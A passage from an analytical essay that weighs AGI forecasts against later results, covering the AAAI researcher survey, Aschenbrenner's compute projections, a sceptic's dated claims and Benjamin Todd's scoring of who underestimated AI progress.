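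Other answers suggest that many respondents doubted neural networks of any size. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% thought neural networks alone would not be enough for AGI. In AAAI's chapter on reasoning, 62% estimated that symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic, would have to supply at least half of the techniques for human-level reasoning. Among the systems of 2026, Claude wrote its proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, whose checker is a symbolic program, and Astra wrote its own programs to play some of the ARC-AGI-3 games. It is hard to say how these systems bear on the respondents' doubts, because they could count as the hybrids that respondents had in mind or as neural networks that use tools.

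According to The Decoder, the panel's list of weaknesses included poor long-term planning, no continuous learning, and no structured memory of past events. Planning has since improved a great deal, at least in software, but the lack of lasting memory remains.

Researchers can doubt scaling and still be confident that AGI will arrive. Tech Brew (2025) covered a survey in which 51% of AI researchers said that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. The question was about AI research in general and included no date, so someone could agree and also be among the 76% in the AAAI survey who doubted scaling.

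No later survey seems to have repeated the AAAI question. The closest is a 2024 survey reported in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which says in its title that respondents expected advanced AI "sooner than we thought". That survey asked when AI will reach human-level abilities, not whether scaling will get it there. So we don't know how many of AAAI's respondents would give the same answer after the results of 2026.

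### Aschenbrenner's forecast from the GPT series

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast based on the GPT series. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, compares GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler. Aschenbrenner estimated the inputs behind that progress, projected similar growth in them to the end of 2027, and concluded that AGI by then was "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant a system that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

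Aschenbrenner split the growth into three parts. More training compute and better algorithms would each add about half an order of magnitude a year, or 3.2-fold, so together they would increase effective compute tenfold a year. Over the four and three-quarter years from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027, that gives nearly five orders of magnitude, which was his best guess. A laboratory that had needed three months to train GPT-4 could then train an equally good model in about a minute. The third part, which he called "unhobbling", would turn chatbots into agents that could work for weeks on their own.

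| Component | Forecast for the end of 2027 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 100 times GPT-4's very likely, 1,000 times plausible | 45 times |
| Better algorithms | 10 to 1,000 times as efficient, best guess 100 | No agreed measurement |
| Longer thinking | Months of work on one problem | About a week of human work, in software |
| Using a computer | Any app a remote worker would use | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 |
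| Learning on the job | Settles in like a new employee | Keeps little between sessions |
| Result | A "drop-in remote worker" | Below the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff |

The forecast for compute has done well so far. Astra came out three and a half years after GPT-4, so in orders of magnitude the actual and predicted increases are

$$\log_{10}45\approx 1.65\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5\times 3.5=1.75$$

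Reaching 100 times GPT-4's compute would take a training run only 2.2 times the size of Astra's, and the 400,000 chips reportedly planned for the next model would be more than enough. Reaching 1,000 times GPT-4's compute by the end of 2027 looks unlikely, because it would take a run 22 times the size of Astra's.

The algorithmic part is much harder to check. Aschenbrenner took his rate of half an order of magnitude (about 3-fold) a year largely from Epoch AI. Later estimates range from 1.6-fold a year in small experiments to about 10-fold when they include post-training. His figure falls within that range, but the range is too wide to confirm it.

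His best individual prediction was about unhobbling. He thought that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to notice their errors, make plans and search for solutions, which would let them use far more compute at test time. Within months, OpenAI released o1, which works much like this. He also hoped that very long prompts would let a model settle into a company the way a new employee does, but that has not worked out yet. The overall forecast isn't wrong yet, because its deadline is still a year away. But a model fell short of Epoch AI's standards for its own staff in November, so models have a lot to improve in that time.

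In his chapter, Aschenbrenner in effect rejects the strict reading and expects the loose one to prove right, though people sometimes cite him as the leading believer in compute alone. He estimates that algorithms and unhobbling together might account for "maybe even a majority of the gains". For example, the GPT-4 base model scored 5% on a set of METR tasks for agents. Post-training raised that to 20%, and better post-training, tools and software around the model raised it to nearly 40%, all without a larger base model. Aschenbrenner also warned that laboratories were running out of text, and that without new methods "we'd plateau" in spite of the investment.

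When MATH, a set of competition problems, appeared in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of it. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", the paper that introduced it, said that larger budgets and models would be an impractical way to reach strong mathematical reasoning and that new algorithms would probably be necessary. Models reached 50% within about a year, which Aschenbrenner treats as a defeat for the sceptics. They were wrong if they expected slow progress, but the paper may have been right that new methods were needed. In the same chapter, Aschenbrenner credits step-by-step reasoning with the equivalent of more than ten times the compute on such problems, and post-training with raising GPT-4's score from about 50% to 72%.

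The weakest step is converting orders of magnitude into school years. It assumes that a second increase of the same size will bring an equally large jump in ability, but only one earlier jump supports this, and nobody has a unit for measuring the jumps. The models of 2026 also don't fit anywhere on the scale. They can prove theorems that had defeated specialists for decades but don't retain the work in the next session, a combination not found in any schoolchild or graduate.

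### Sceptical forecasts from 2025

Sceptics have made fewer forecasts with dates and numbers. One exception is a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who made several checkable claims in 2025.

| Claim | Date | Evidence by December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is "pretty slow and incremental", and models can't solve the easy puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 | April 2025 | Best score 95.8% | Refuted |
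| Models won't improve quickly at agentic tasks | October 2025 | The length of software tasks they can do doubles every 3.6 months | Refuted for software |
| A model will fail at a video game it has never seen | October 2025 | Astra learned unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than people | Refuted for small games |
| Companies that adopt AI gain little from it | October 2025 | 37% report any effect on operating profit, the same share as before | Still open |
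| There will be no AGI on January 1, 2030, and none in sight | April 2025 | – | Not yet due |
| The chance of AGI within seven years is below 0.1% | October 2025 | – | Not yet due |

In the discussion of the April post, its writer called ARC-AGI-2 a low bar and said that a high score within a few years would show incremental progress toward AGI. GPT-6.2 achieved a high score in about 19 months. The writer had also said in advance that even a perfect score wouldn't make a system an AGI, so the result refutes the claim about speed but not the claim about AGI. Another participant had suggested that models might fail at such puzzles for a generation or two and then suddenly master them, which is roughly what happened.

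The sceptic was right about the flat line, though. Every general-purpose model in OpenAI's series scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-2, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5, which was the largest pretraining run of its time. Scores rose with the arrival of reasoning models. The sceptic's forecast about AI failed within two years, but the argument still holds up fairly well against the strict reading.

The claim about companies also holds up better than AI developers' high revenue may suggest. The writer proposed measuring how much profit AI brings to the businesses that buy it, since a developer's revenue shows only that customers are paying. By that measure, much less has changed than in mathematics or software.

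The remaining questions are mostly about definition and confidence. The October post requires an AGI to learn from as few examples as a person does and to match human reliability, even on tasks that people get right 99.999% of the time. Current models clearly miss the second requirement, and they may still miss it in 2032. But a probability below 0.1% leaves almost no room for error, and the same writer's expectations about agents and new games turned out wrong within 14 months. A more cautious sceptic could still doubt that AGI will arrive by 2032 without putting the probability so low.

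### Todd's scoring of the forecasts

Most groups of forecasters, not only sceptics, underestimated recent AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with the results, including forecasts Todd had made for a panel in August 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts were more accurate but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

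| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
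| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters on both benchmarks, so the average forecaster missed by even more. The largest error, in the last row, comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. The Riemann hypothesis is a Millennium Prize problem, and its proof came 28 years before the respondents' median date. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025. Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

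Todd gives two reasons for the errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and forecasters didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so many of Todd's own forecasts assumed a rate between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misjudged how scores rise. On an S-shaped curve, the odds of a right answer grow by a steady factor. If the odds double at every step, a model that starts at 2% goes to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and 57%. The first step adds 2 points and the last adds 17, although the underlying improvement is the same.

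Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue, $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, may turn out too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers had considered extreme, underestimated the revenue of the largest AI company, but events overall have moved more slowly than it predicted, at 70–90% of its pace.

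AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled 5 of its 12 forecasts by August and counted only one as correct, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses include Elon Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code that year. The site is anonymous and covers "the loudest public predictions", so its success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Its results also conflict less with Todd's than they seem to. Todd found that company leaders' six-month forecasts tended to come true in 6 to 18 months, and many of those would count as failures in a ledger with fixed deadlines.

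None of this shows that compute is why progress surprised forecasters. Todd names four drivers of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and the software that turns models into agents. Their separate effects can't be determined from the scores. Training compute is a poor explanation because its growth seems to have slowed since GPT-4, while benchmark scores have exceeded nearly every forecast. Unless forecasters had expected it to grow even more slowly, they must have underestimated something else, such as better methods or the compute that companies use to run experiments and answer queries.

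### Where individual researchers stand

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, was an early believer in scale. Aschenbrenner opens by quoting Sutskever's remark from about 2015 that the models "just want to learn". By October 2025, Sutskever had said that the benefits of scaling up pretraining had levelled off. This is a notable rejection of the strict reading because he helped build the GPT models, but it doesn't count against using more compute in other ways.

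Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in February 2025 that "just scaling up" large language models would not lead to human-level AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. The word "just" limits his claim to the strict reading too. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI study, said in IBM's *Beyond big models* that models would need to "truly understand, not just predict". Her objection is broader, since it might also apply to a reasoning model built on text prediction, but it is hard to test without specifying what observable behavior would count as understanding. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to the AAAI report, told New Scientist, as quoted by TechSpot, that it was a mistake to invest so much in scaling without a comparable effort to understand how the models work.

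Marcus is harder to classify because his recent arguments, in the *Nature* exchange and in his reply to Jensen Huang, concern whether good performance amounts to general intelligence at all. They challenge the last step in the case for compute, and would apply however a company had produced the performance.

The optimists mostly hold the loose reading. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said by early 2025 that AGI "could come as early as 2026". *AGI, ASI, A*I* quotes him basing a date of 2026 or 2027 on the rate at which models' abilities were increasing. Better methods had contributed to that rate along with compute, so extending it assumes that methods will keep improving. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says in the same article that about half of the company's effort goes into scaling, which suggests that the company does not consider scaling enough. John Schulman, a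 co-founder of OpenAI, says "it's hard to know what we need".

So the strict reading has few defenders even among people who expect AGI soon. They disagree with the sceptics mainly about how much invention is still necessary and how long it will take. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that needing a new paradigm wouldn't delay AGI by much. Five years passed between the invention of the Transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and a new method could start with today's data centers. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from LeCun's view that AGI is far off, but it leaves open when someone will find the method. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a stronger sceptical view, that current systems may also be unable to invent their successors. METR's finding that AI has probably sped up Anthropic's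 research weakens this view only a little.

### How much weight to give opinion

O'Donovan and colleagues object to surveys that ask researchers for predictions, because such surveys present researchers as having privileged access to the future and hide how uncertain and divided they are. They also recommend scepticism towards people with political or financial stakes, which is sensible for company leaders, whose forecasts help to raise money. Yet in Todd's comparison those leaders' forecasts were more accurate than independent researchers', perhaps because the leaders had seen unreleased models. A financial interest is a reason to check a forecast, but it doesn't show which way the forecast is wrong.

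Treating the AAAI survey as separate evidence also risks counting the same findings twice. Its respondents had presumably seen the weak results on unfamiliar puzzles and the lack of lasting memory that critics cite directly. The majority view adds evidence only if respondents knew more than had been published, but most worked in universities, away from the largest models.

Direct tests, where they exist, should count for more than expert opinion. The near-zero scores of ever larger base models on ARC puzzles are better evidence against the strict reading than the 76% survey figure, and OpenAI's successful forecast of GPT-4's loss is better evidence for scaling than any executive's confidence. Expert opinion matters more on untested questions, such as whether a model that keeps learning will need a new design. Even there, it should be treated as highly uncertain, because the field's median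 forecast for one result was 2054 and the result came in 2026.
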